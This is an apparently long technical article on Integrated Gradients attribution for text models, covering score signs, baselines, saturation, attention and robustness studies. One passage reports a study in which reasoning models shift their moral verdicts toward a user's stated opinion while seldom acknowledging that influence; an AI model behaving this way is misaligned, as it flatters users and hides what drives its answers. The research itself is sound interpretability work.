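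If both logits start from 0 at the baseline and every word's contribution is additive, the same word gets these scores:

| Target output | IG score of the word | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the target class | +1 | +1 |
| Logit of the rival class | +2 | +2 |
| Target logit minus rival logit | −1 | −1 |
| Probability of the target class | −0.23 | −0.15 |

Every sign in the table is correct for its row, but the +1 measures the word's effect on a logit, so it doesn't show that the word makes the prediction more probable. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A word that adds 1 to every logit scores +1 for each class and leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

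With more than two classes, a small change in the input changes the log probability of class *t* by

$$d\log P_t = dz_t - \sum_c P_c\,dz_c$$

where *z* stands for the logits and the sum runs over all classes. A word therefore raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than the average change, weighted by the current probabilities.

With a contrastive target, Integrated Gradients explains the difference between two outputs, so the sign of a word's score can depend on which outputs are compared. If a word adds 1 to the logit for "positive", 2 to "neutral" and nothing to "negative", it scores +1 for positive against negative and −1 for positive against neutral. For a language model, the target can be the log probability of one whole answer minus that of another.

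Heat maps placed side by side may also use different targets. In a course notebook, Potts (2022) uses the positive-class logit to explain "They said it would be great, and they were right" and the negative-class logit for the same sentence ending in "wrong". Each target matches the sentence's label, but, as with "very bad", a word could then appear in different colors even if it had the same effect in both sentences. Recomputing both maps for one target, preferably positive minus negative, would make them easier to compare.

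### Baselines that already favor a class

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. Suppose a sentiment model gives a baseline of mask tokens a 0.9 probability of being positive and a real review 0.7. The review's scores must add up to −0.2 even though the model predicts "positive", so a reader would see more negative color than positive.

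Individual words can change sign for the same reason. In an additive model, a word's score is its own contribution minus that of the token it replaces. If a mask token contributes 0.5 to the positive logit and "fine" contributes 0.3, "fine" scores −0.2, which is exactly the effect of replacing the mask with "fine". Most readers have in mind the effect of having "fine" there instead of nothing, which is +0.3.

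Aghababaei and colleagues therefore looked for a baseline that BERTAgent rates close to zero. They tried filling it with zero vectors, mask tokens, padding tokens or the average of all word embeddings. Zero vectors gave the lowest outputs at most text lengths. Mask tokens gave a fairly constant output, while padding and average embeddings peaked on short texts and settled at a high level on long ones. With those last two baselines, the total that the scores must add up to can change with a text's length even when its rating stays the same.

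The thesis code divides the gap between the rating and the sum of the scores equally among the words, which can change a score's sign. Apart from approximation error, the gap is the baseline output. If the baseline output is 0.3 and the sentence has ten words, each word gains 0.03, and a score of −0.02 becomes +0.01. The corrected scores add up to the rating, but the added 0.03 does not depend on which word receives it.

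### A word that changes sign between essays

Two studies of automated essay grading describe words whose scores change sign from one input to another. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) examined two graders, SkipFlow and MANN. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) added a third, which puts a single output layer on top of BERT and is the only transformer of the three. SkipFlow models how an essay's meaning develops, while MANN, a memory network, compares each essay with stored examples of every grade. Agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect, was 0.764 for SkipFlow, 0.78 for MANN and 0.74 for the BERT grader.

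The essays were high school students' answers to eight prompts, from a public competition dataset. They averaged 150 words for reading comprehension, 350 for argumentative essays and 650 for one of the two storytelling prompts. The target output was the predicted grade. The researchers chose an all-zero baseline because they reasoned that an empty essay deserves a grade of 0, and they kept MANN's stored examples fixed along the path. They used 20 to 50 repetitions and accepted an error of up to 5% in the total.

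SkipFlow gave no credit to anything after roughly the first 30% of an essay. A word that had a negative score in one part of an essay was usually negative in the rest of it too. On a prompt about censorship in libraries, "books" and "magazines" were negative throughout, "materials" and "censored" were positive, and "library" scored nothing. The researchers found no pattern in which words were positive and which were negative.

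MANN's scores were spread over the whole essay, and the same word could be positive in one essay and negative in another. Within any one essay, the word kept the same sign overall, even in very different contexts. Parekh and colleagues say the sign changed between essays of different lengths, whereas Singla and colleagues mention only different essays. Neither study reports how many reversals occurred or how removing such a word affected the grade.

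MANN also gave more weight to function words such as "is", "about" and "my" than to topical words such as "reading", "exercise" and "coach". On the library prompt, its most positive words included "to", "of" and "are", and its most negative ones included "shelves", "libraries" and "music". SkipFlow's top words were more relevant, including "offensive" and "censorship".

In the BERT grader, most of the weight fell on the classification token and the separator token, which BERT's tokenizer adds to every text. On the library prompt, the classification token was among the most positive tokens and the separator among the most negative. These tokens received scores only because the baseline differed from the essay at their positions, since a token that is identical in both scores exactly zero. Aghababaei and colleagues keep both tokens in their baseline, so both score zero.

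Both studies also replaced the highest- and lowest-scoring 10% of words with their nearest neighbors among GloVe word embeddings, which they call synonyms.

| Grader | Average change in grade | Words in the top 20% whose scores changed | Words in the bottom 20% whose scores changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow (2020) | 4.8% | 18.3% | 27.6% |
| SkipFlow (2021) | 9.8% | 20.3% | 22.5% |
| MANN (both studies) | 2.4% | 9.5% | 26.0% |
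| BERT (2021) | 3% | 34% | 45% |

These figures can't be read as a rate of sign reversal because the studies don't specify whether a "change" means a new sign, a new size or a new rank. Half of the words in each group had been swapped for other words, so the table doesn't isolate unedited tokens either.

### Did the model or the method cause the changes?

The graders themselves behaved oddly. Adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's grade for every essay on one prompt, by half of the grading scale on average. Adding "grandkids auditory auditory" on another prompt lowered 97% of the grades. In one essay, a false claim inserted at the beginning got positive IG scores with all three graders. The grade rose by one point out of 30 with SkipFlow and BERT and stayed the same with MANN. For SkipFlow and BERT, then, IG was not at fault for crediting the false claim, because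 the positive scores matched the direction in which the grade moved.

Word order also had little effect on the grades. Shuffling an essay's sentences changed the grade by 10% with SkipFlow, 2% with MANN and 3% with BERT. Both studies report that the word scores changed by less than 0.002%. This cannot be the typical change for each word, because completeness requires the scores to reflect a 10% change in the grade. About half of the changed grades rose and half fell, so the figure is probably an average in which increases and decreases cancel.

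MANN's insensitivity to word order would explain why a word keeps its sign within an essay. If a model ignores position, two occurrences of a word are interchangeable inputs with equal values, so IG must give them equal scores. The consistent sign then reflects the model correctly, even if the surrounding sentences are very different.

Ignoring order does not make a model additive, so a word's effect can still vary between essays. Imagine a grader that computes 2*c* + *f* − *cf*, where *c* measures the amount of relevant content and *f* the total contribution of function words. One function word that adds 0.1 to *f* gets the following scores:

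| Content *c* | IG score of the word | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.075 | +0.05 |
| 1.5 | +0.025 | −0.05 |
| 3.0 | −0.050 | −0.20 |

The word helps essays with little content and hurts those with more, and its effect changes sign at *c* = 1. Its IG score changes sign only at *c* = 2, because IG also averages over points where the content is still weak. Between those values, the score has the wrong sign. Longer essays tend to contain more content, so a model like this would produce the pattern that Parekh and colleagues describe. The sign change would come from the model, but IG would shift the point at which it appears.

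Numerical error may also cause sign reversals. In a 350-word essay, the average word accounts for about 0.3% of the grade, far less than the permitted 5% error in the total. That error is unlikely to fall entirely on one word, but it is large enough that a small score could have the wrong sign.

The 2020 study contains some indirect evidence that the signs were informative. On a storytelling prompt, the researchers rebuilt each essay from the highest-scoring 80% of its words. With SkipFlow, 80% of these shortened essays got a higher grade than the original and 9% got a lower one. With MANN, 31% got a higher grade and 3% a lower one. If the ranking took account of sign, the words left out were the most negative ones, and removing them raised grades more often than it lowered them.

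In a companion test, by contrast, deleting the "least attributed" 20% of words raised the grade in only about 0.3% of essays and lowered it in 18% with SkipFlow and 32% with MANN. If both tests had used the same ranking, they would have left almost the same words in place. Perhaps the deletion test ranked words by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, but the study does not explain the discrepancy.

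The published results do not show which of the two causes explains MANN's reversals. A simple test would be to take a word whose scores have opposite signs in two essays, delete it from each, and check whether the grades move in opposite directions. A result for MANN would be weak evidence about transformers, though, since the studies report no such reversals for BERT.

### What theory guarantees about signs

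A function that never decreases cannot get negative scores along an upward path. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the gradient and the movement are both at least zero at every point on such a path, so their product is too. They also show that a path that doubles back can give such a function a negative score. Their added axiom, non-decreasing positivity, excludes methods that do this by requiring non-negative scores for functions that never decrease.

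A word's IG score and leave-one-out effect both depend on an average of the word's gradient. If that gradient has the same sign for every combination of word strengths between the baseline and the full sentence, the score and the effect must have that sign too. In "not very good", the gradient for "not" is −1.2*p*(1 + *v*), which is never positive, so its score and effect are both negative. The gradient for "very" is *p*(1 − 1.2*n*), which changes sign as "not" grows stronger, so its score and effect may have opposite signs.

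For a real token, the relevant quantity is how fast the output changes as the whole embedding moves from its baseline value to its real value. IG already computes this at each step and then averages it. Users could keep the separate values and look for tokens whose contribution changes sign along the path. This check would flag both "very" and "good" in the example. A token that isn't flagged could still have a score whose sign disagrees with its leave-one-out effect, because that effect depends on points that are not on the path.

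In their impossibility theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues treat deciding whether raising a feature raises the output as a statistical test. The test's sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which a user correctly identifies a yes and a no, in the worst case over all models considered. For IG and similar methods, these rates add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

The proof constructs models whose scores mislead the user. Near the input, a model's output can either rise or fall. Completeness constrains only the total change from the baseline, so the output can change elsewhere along the path to produce any chosen score. A function with this shape needs only a few linear pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

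Bilodeau and colleagues also ask how often the sign is wrong in a very simple family of models, *F*(*x*) = *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. At *x* = 1, they find that the score and the local gradient disagree in sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. For *n* = 2 and baselines of 0.8 and −0.8 with equal weight, the score is 0.36*a* − 1 and the gradient is 2*a* − 1. They disagree when *a* lies between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. (The preprint's conditions leave out a requirement, which baselines that average zero satisfy. With a single baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree in only about 2% of the models.)

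In their experiments, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then compared the scores with what happened when they moved a feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range. IG was close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, as one would expect for small changes, but not on the image datasets.

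### Removing negatively scored tokens

The best counter-evidence among these studies comes from *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for steering language models. The method uses IG to find the tokens that push a model towards a preferred answer or away from it. Its target output is the log probability of the preferred answer minus that of the dispreferred one. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

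In both models, which are transformers with several billion parameters, removing the tokens with the most negative scores substantially increased the preference for the preferred answer, and removing those with the most positive scores reduced it. Both effects match the signs of the scores. The researchers measured them by running the models again on the changed input, which is much closer to a leave-one-out test than to forming an impression from a heat map.

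The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns only the worst case. It also doesn't show that signs are reliable in general, because Nguyen and colleagues removed groups of tokens with extreme scores and averaged over many questions. A token with a small score, like "very" at 0.1, would rarely be in such a group. Even an extreme score can mislead in a single sentence. In "not very good", the word "good" has the highest score, but removing it raises the output from −0.4 to 0.

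To correct the model's internal activations, the researchers mask the selected tokens, record how the activations change across 50 examples, and add the resulting direction to the activations whenever the model generates text. The steered model's accuracy indirectly tests the token selection. On TruthfulQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 34.15% to 38.47% with randomly chosen tokens, 41.68% with plain gradients and 47.37% with IG. IG thus found more useful tokens than chance did, although random tokens also improved accuracy.

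The choice of target mattered less than the choice of tokens. When the researchers explained the probability of a single answer instead of the contrast, Llama still reached 45.29%, and Qwen reached 57.02%, compared with 59.85% with the contrast. They approximated the integral with five steps instead of the usual 20 to 300. That was evidently enough to pick out three influential tokens of each sign, but it gives little assurance that the signs are correct for tokens with scores in between.

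## Why words that were not edited change their scores

Suppose someone replaces one word in a sentence and runs IG again with the same baseline. Completeness requires the changes in the scores to add up to the change in the output, but it doesn't determine which words' scores change. If the edit raises the output by 0.3, the edited position may gain 0.8 while its neighbors lose a total of 0.5. An edit that doesn't change the output can still change every score, as long as the changes sum to zero.

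An unedited token has the same embedding in both versions of the text, so its difference from the baseline is also the same. Its score can change only if its average gradient along the path changes, which means that the edited word affects how strongly the output responds to the unedited one. Interactions, saturation and attention can all have this effect. Replacing a word makes a cleaner comparison than inserting one, because an insertion also changes the positions of later words, which most language models take into account.

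### Interactions and saturation

A word's score includes a share of each interaction it takes part in, so editing another word can change its score. For example, adding "very" raised the score of "good" from 1 to 1.5. The leave-one-out effect of "good" also rose, from 1 to 2. A reader who expected "good" to keep its score was therefore wrongly assuming that its effect on the model's output doesn't depend on the other words.

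Saturation doesn't require any special relationship between the words. Suppose word *i* supplies an amount of evidence $e_i$, and the model adds up the evidence and passes the total through a function *g*:

$$F = g(S), \qquad S = \sum_i e_i$$

From a zero baseline, the total at fraction α of the path is α*S*, and the gradient for every word is the slope of *g* at that point. The score of word *i* is therefore

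$$\mathrm{score}(i) = e_i\int_0^1 g'(\alpha S)\,d\alpha = \frac{e_i}{S}\,\big(g(S)-g(0)\big)$$

because the average slope between 0 and *S* is the total rise divided by *S*. Each word gets its share of the evidence times the total change in output.

Sundararajan and Najmi list this property, proportionality, among their axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain it with investors whose return depends only on the total invested, so each payout is proportional to the stake. They admit that the axiom seems more sensible for sharing returns than for explaining models. In a fund whose returns are leveling off, a new investor reduces everyone else's payout even though their stakes haven't changed.

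The function tanh levels off in this way, rising steeply from 0 and flattening out just below 1. With words of strength 1, it gives these results:

| Number of words | Output | IG score of each word | Leave-one-out effect of each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The third word raises the output by 0.03 but scores 0.33. The other 0.30 comes from the two words that were already there, which lose 0.15 each. Their lower IG scores correctly show that each word now matters less, but understate the drop. Their leave-one-out effects fall even faster, because removing one word changes the output less when others supply the same evidence.

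Adding an opposing word has the reverse effect. If a word of strength −1 is added to two words of strength 1, the total falls from 2 to 1 and the output from 0.96 to 0.76. The two positive words now score 0.76 each, up from 0.48, and the new word scores −0.76. Adding a criticism to a favorable review can therefore raise the scores of the words of praise. These higher scores also reflect the model's behavior, because removing either positive word now lowers the output by 0.76, compared with 0.20 before.

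If saturation of a single total *S* is the only cause, the scores of all the unedited words change by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The change also disappears when the user explains *S* instead of *g*(*S*). In a two-class classifier, this means explaining the logit difference instead of the probability, but earlier layers may saturate too, so some of the change may remain.

Repeated text often causes saturation. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that rewording or reordering parts of a long prompt can shift attribution scores when the output stays the same. They give the example of a walker who hears "turn left" from two people and something different from a third. In their view, an explanation should credit the first person and give almost nothing to the second, who added no information.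 Their method, RISE, scores each passage by how much it reveals about the output once the rest of the prompt is known. But this rule gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, as they prove themselves, so it can't credit the first speaker either. Copying a passage would take the original from a positive score to zero, whereas in the tanh example IG only lowers it from 0.76 to 0.48. (The preprint also states that adding redundant text leaves the other scores unchanged, which cannot hold for an exact copy.)

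### Attention weights compete

In a transformer, tokens exchange information through attention. At each position, the model computes an attention score for every token that the position can attend to. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the model uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' values. Because the total is fixed, adding a token reduces the combined weight of the other tokens.

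When a token with value 1 is the only token, it has all the weight and the output is 1. Adding a second token with value 0.4 and equal weight lowers the output to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the weights stay equal along the path and the baseline sets both values to zero, IG gives the new token 0.2 and the original token 0.5, which is half its earlier score even though it was not edited.

The new token scores +0.2 even though adding it lowered the output by 0.3. Whether this sign is wrong depends on what counts as removing the token. Setting its value to zero while it keeps half of the attention lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.5, so its effect is +0.2, which matches IG. Deleting it gives all the attention back to the original token and raises the output from 0.7 to 1, so its effect is −0.3. People who edit text usually think of removal as deletion.

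If the new token's value had been 1, the edit would have left the output at 1 but still halved the original token's score to 0.5, even though that token was not edited.

Real attention scores depend on the embeddings, so they also grow along the path. Suppose the new token, again with value 0.4, reaches an attention score of 2 while the original token's score stays at 0. The new token then takes 88% of the weight, and the output falls to 0.47. IG gives the original token 0.28, more than twice its final weight of 0.12, because the new token's attention score is still low early on the path. The new token scores 0.19, the sum of 0.29 for its value and −0.10 for drawing attention away from a token with a higher value.

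*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) derives a formula for this competition. If component *i* of the model adds $C_{ij}$ to the attention score of each position *j*, its IG score for the weight on position *s* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the weight on position *j* at fraction *t* of the path. A component gets credit only for favoring position *s* over the weighted average of all positions. Adding the same amount to every position earns nothing. A newly inserted token joins that average and takes weight from the others, so it can change the score of every component, including those that come entirely from unedited tokens.

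*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) considers the case where other tokens can supply nearly the same information. Raising one token's attention score then takes attention weight from tokens that are almost as useful, so the output hardly changes. The gradient for the attention score is close to zero even if the gradient for the attention weight is large. Adding a near-duplicate of an unedited token can therefore remove most of the attribution that the token received through its attention score.

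*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that attention weights must spread out as a text gets longer, provided the attention scores stay within a fixed range. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most 5, no token in a 10,000-token text can get more than about 1.5% of the weight.

### Studies that changed a few words

In 2021 and 2022, several groups changed a few words in a text and compared the attribution scores before and after. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), Sinha, Chen and colleagues built ExplainFooler, an algorithm that replaces words with near-synonyms. Among the replacements that keep the predicted class the same, it picks the ones that change the scores most. For comparison, they also picked from these replacements at random. They computed IG with 50 steps and a baseline of padding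 tokens.

The table gives their results for movie-review sentences. The correlations compare the word rankings before and after the edit, with 1 meaning an identical order. Values for random replacements are in parentheses.

| Model | Under 10% of words replaced | 40–50% replaced | Average confidence, original and after four replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.31 (0.47) | 0.97, 0.82 |
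| RoBERTa | 0.64 (0.81) | 0.42 (0.48) | 0.98, 0.98 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 0.53 (0.73) | 0.14 (0.36) | 0.97, 0.91 |

Random replacements account for much of the disagreement, so the ranking can change without a deliberate attack. However, the replacements only had to preserve the predicted class, so the model's confidence could change. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick". The prediction stayed negative, but confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57. If the scores explained that probability, completeness required them to change. A fall in confidence is less likely to explain the RoBERTa results, because that model's average confidence stayed at 0.98.

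Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran a similar attack on six kinds of model and five datasets. They allowed only replacements, since insertions and deletions change the length of the text, and again required the same predicted class. In a movie review, replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" lowered the correlation between the original and new IG scores to 0.18. In a news story, the correlation fell to −0.07 while the model's confidence went from 0.99 to 0.97. One replacement in that story was "clinton" for "rumsfeld", though the two are not synonyms. When the researchers randomized parts of the attack, they found that choosing the best replacement mattered more than choosing which word to replace.

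*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a later attack that used a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. The paper also divides the change in the scores by the difference between the two texts, so that a large change counts for more when the edit is small. Changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" gave a correlation of −0.05, although a correlation over so few tokens means little. Confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.95 in that example and rose from 0.78 to 0.95 in another, so the output can change even when the predicted class stays the same.

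*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) compared four kinds of edit to 872 sentences, using a RoBERTa sentiment model. It counted an edit as successful if the predicted class stayed the same and the similarity between the scores before and after the edit fell below a threshold.

| Edit | Average number of words changed | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
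| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different inflection | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the misspellings changed the highest-scoring word and the deletions removed the lowest-scoring ones. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that misspelling the top word spreads its credit over the other words, as one would expect if the remaining evidence were enough for the same prediction.

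Their measure, cosine similarity, can't confirm this because it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores. Suppose four words score 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and a misspelling reduces the first score to zero. If the output falls by 0.8, the other words can keep their scores. If the output stays the same, they have to gain 0.8 in total, which brings each to 0.47 if they share it equally. The cosine similarity with the original scores is 0.40 in both cases. Most of the misspelled sentences had a similarity of around 0.4.

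Rank correlations have a related problem when they include the edited words. In a 20-token sentence, moving one word from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the correlation to 0.71, even if the other 19 keep their order. Moving the top two words to the bottom two places lowers it to 0.46. A synonym will rarely rank that far below the word it replaces, but a correlation of 0.65 after one or two replacements doesn't prove that the unedited words changed places. The synonym tests on essay graders had the same weakness. To measure what happens to unedited words, a study would have to leave the edited ones out of the comparison and report the change in the target output.

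### The same prediction from different words

The substitution studies took changes in the scores as evidence that the explanations were fragile or unfaithful. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, replied that the model itself may have processed the two texts differently. They point out that a predicted class reveals very little about how the model reached it. In a task with two classes, even random reasoning gives the same answer half the time.

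Ju and colleagues tested this with a model in which the words behind a prediction are visible. One part of the model selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and a separate classifier receives only those words. The model reached 85.6% accuracy on movie-review sentences. They then searched for synonym replacements that kept the prediction the same but changed the selection as much as possible. When they replaced 10% of the words, the new selection shared no words with the original in 31.8% of the sentences, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they replaced 20%, this rose to 50.5%. In these cases, a faithful explanation of the prediction would have had to change completely.

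This shows that changing a few synonyms can make a model reach the same answer from different words. We can't infer from it how much of the change in ExplainFooler's scores reflected a real change in the words the model relied on, because Ju and colleagues built their model to make all-or-nothing choices and searched for the worst cases. An ordinary transformer uses all the words and may shift its reliance among them more gradually.

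Ju and colleagues recommend testing attribution methods on models that resist adversarial edits and leaving out low-confidence predictions. The ExplainFooler results suggest that neither is enough to produce stable scores. BERT with adversarial training had the lowest correlations of the three models, even with random replacements, and RoBERTa's correlations stayed low while its confidence remained high. However, the results didn't include an ordinary BERT for comparison. Training a model to keep its predicted class also doesn't necessarily make it reach that class in the same way.

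Stability is not evidence of faithfulness either. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) weights points on the path unequally to reduce the influence of irregular gradients. On image models, its scores were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. It separates the change in scores after an edit into a part due to the model's gradients and a part due to the path weights. Plain IG weights every point equally, so any change in its scores comes entirely from the gradients. Some of these gradients are at points that correspond to no real input, and smoothing the gradients could remove an artefact or hide a real change.

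### A suggestion added to a prompt

An experiment on reasoning models shows that unedited tokens can carry an edit's influence. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B descriptions of ethically complicated situations and asked whether each description's author was in the wrong. In one version of each prompt, the user said just before the question that they thought the author was in the wrong but were curious what the model thought. This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. The models seldom mentioned the suggestion. A search of 500 responses from each found at least 4 explicit acknowledgements from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek.

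To compare the two prompts, the researchers ran the same finished response through the model with each one. The prompts contained the same question and differed only in the suggestion. At every position in the response, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens.

They then trained a small network to change the model's internal states. Halfway through the model, the network adds a vector to the state at each token to move the next-token probabilities under one prompt towards those under the other. They measured success by the reduction in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For DeepSeek, the trained changes removed 47.8% of the divergence.

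IG scored these vectors rather than the input words. The baseline was the model with no vectors added, the path increased all the vectors together in 16 steps, and the target output was the reduction in divergence. A high score for a token means changing the internal state at that position helped reproduce the effect of adding or removing the suggestion.

Many of the highest scores fell on tokens with little meaning. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indents and 23.1% of double line breaks were in the top 5% of tokens by size of score. Words from the question also scored highly. For example, "wrong" was in the top 5% in 29.5% of cases for Gemma and 34.1% for DeepSeek. The rate across all tokens is 5% by definition, so these rates are several times what chance would produce. Periods are also on the researchers' list of tokens that often score highly, but only because they are common. Their rates,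 5.2% and 5.3%, are close to average. The evidence is therefore much weaker for punctuation than for whitespace in Gemma or question words in both models.

Im and colleagues checked the scores by removing one vector at a time and rerunning the rest of the model. In each response, they tested the five vectors with the largest scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between a vector's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Vector length predicted the effect less well, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so the IG scores reflected more than the size of each change. For a competing attribution method, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.16.

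The researchers chose half of the tested vectors for their extreme scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The correlation was lower when they included every token in ten responses. They suspect that noise matters more for the many tokens with small scores. The scores were therefore good at finding a few influential positions but less reliable for ranking the rest.

The trained network might also have reproduced the effect in a way that the original model doesn't. To rule this out, the researchers used activation patching, copying the model's own internal states at the question and filler tokens from the run under one prompt into the run under the other. Filler meant whitespace for Gemma and line breaks and punctuation for DeepSeek. Patching both the question and the filler removed 16.2% of the divergence for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Across the patches, the effect was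 2.3 to 8.1 times that of patching the same number of random tokens.

So part of the suggestion's influence passed through tokens that were the same in both versions. Most of the divergence remained after patching, though, so these tokens don't account for the whole effect. The study covers only one kind of suggestion and one task.

### Telling real changes from artefacts

The same approach can test an unedited word whose IG score has changed, by removing the word from both versions of the text in the same way and comparing the two leave-one-out effects. If the effect has changed in the same direction as the score, the model relies on the word to a different degree. If the effect is the same in both versions, the change in the score probably comes from points on the path where the words are only partly present.

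Three small models illustrate the possible results. The last one outputs $p + pv + p^3r$, where *p* is the adjective, *v* is "very" and *r* is "really". "Very good" and "really good" both give 2, but IG divides the two interactions differently because *p* is cubed in the second.

| Edit | Score of the unedited word | Its leave-one-out effect | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a third positive word to the tanh model | 0.48 to 0.33 | 0.20 to 0.03 | The model |
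| Adding a second token of value 1 to the attention model | 1 to 0.5 | 1 to 0 | The model |
| Replacing "very" with "really" before "good" | 1.5 to 1.75 | 2 to 2 | The path |

Before running the test, it helps to check that the change in the score is well above the numerical error. The result also depends on how tokens are removed, as the attention example showed, so both versions need the same removal method. When several tokens carry the same information, removing any one of them may have no effect, so it is better to remove them as a group, as Im and colleagues patched groups of tokens.

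Activation patching can then show whether the word carries information about the edit. This method copies the word's internal state from the original run into the edited run. If the word carries that information, the output should move back towards its original value by more than it does when randomly chosen tokens are patched. This works only for words whose internal state can depend on the edit. In a left-to-right model, a word before the edit has the same internal state in both versions, so patching it does nothing. Its IG score can still change because later tokens may use it differently, and only the removal test can detect that.

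Using the original text as the baseline for the edited text can't explain why unedited words change their scores, because every unedited token would score exactly zero. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which compares a prompt with a partly masked copy, likewise starts from a zero embedding difference for every token it holds fixed. This is a sensible way to divide an edit's effect among the edited words, but it leaves out any role the other words play in passing that effect on. Seeing that role requires comparing internal states, where unedited tokens can differ.

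The substitution studies compared one set of scores with another, but they don't report how the substitutions changed the effect of removing an unedited word. Measuring that change for RoBERTa, whose confidence stayed at 0.98, would help determine whether the model relied on different words after the substitution or IG only divided the credit differently.

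## Baselines, straight paths and normalization layers in transformers

The toy models so far have treated a word at half strength as an ordinary input. In a transformer, a word at half strength is an embedding halfway between the baseline's and the word's. No text produces such an embedding, because the vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens with one embedding each. Yet IG takes nearly all of its gradients at points like this, between the baseline and the real input.

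### Points that match no text

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) measured how far these points are from real words. Its word-approximation error is the distance from a path point to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary, averaged over the points and words in a sentence. A path made only of real words would have an error of 0. On SST2, a set of movie-review sentences, IG with a padding baseline had an error of 0.302 for BERT, 0.344 for DistilBERT and 0.669 for RoBERTa.

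A distance alone doesn't show that the gradients mislead, but they might, because training adjusts a model's output only on text and leaves it largely unconstrained between embeddings. In the "not very good" model, a term that was zero for every phrase reversed the sign of the score for "very". A score can therefore depend on behavior that the model never shows on real input.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) raises a second concern, that the path changes all the word vectors at once. Even if every intermediate vector were close to a word, those words might form a sentence with a different meaning. On the path from padding to "the movie was not bad", for example, the vector for "bad" might take on a negative meaning while the vector for "not" is still close to a neutral word. The model would then be processing something like a bad review.

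### One sentence under three baselines

A zero vector has no direction, so it doesn't resemble any word, but the model has usually never seen it. A padding token fills short inputs, and models normally ignore it, so training may leave its embedding close to some words and far from others. Enguehard describes the padding embedding as a vector of zeros, which would make it the same baseline as the zero vector. A mask token replaces words during the training of models such as BERT. Enguehard recommends it as a baseline because a token that has replaced many words should be about equally close to all of them.

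The "not bad" model, *F* = 3*nb* − 2*b*, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. With a zero baseline, both words start at strength 0. Suppose that a padding token in the second position counts as half of "bad" (*b* = 0.5), and that a mask token in the first position counts as half of "not" (*n* = 0.5), because a masked word could be a negation. These values are invented, but the scores follow from them.

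| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of "not" | Score of "bad" | Effect of replacing "bad" with the baseline token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Padding | −1 | 2.25 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Mask | 0 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +1 |

The score for "bad" changes sign when the mask replaces zero as the baseline. The gradient for "bad", 3*n* − 2, is positive once "not" has passed two-thirds of its full strength. This happens a third of the way along the path from the mask baseline, but two-thirds of the way from the zero baseline. Both baselines give an output of 0, and both sets of scores correctly add up to 1, so the totals are no basis for preferring either baseline.

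Enguehard compared padding and mask baselines for trained models on three sentiment datasets. One of his measures, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-scoring 20% of words are removed, so higher is better. Each cell gives IG's result with padding, then with the mask.

| Dataset | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.251, 0.445 | 0.227, 0.405 | 0.235, 0.345 |
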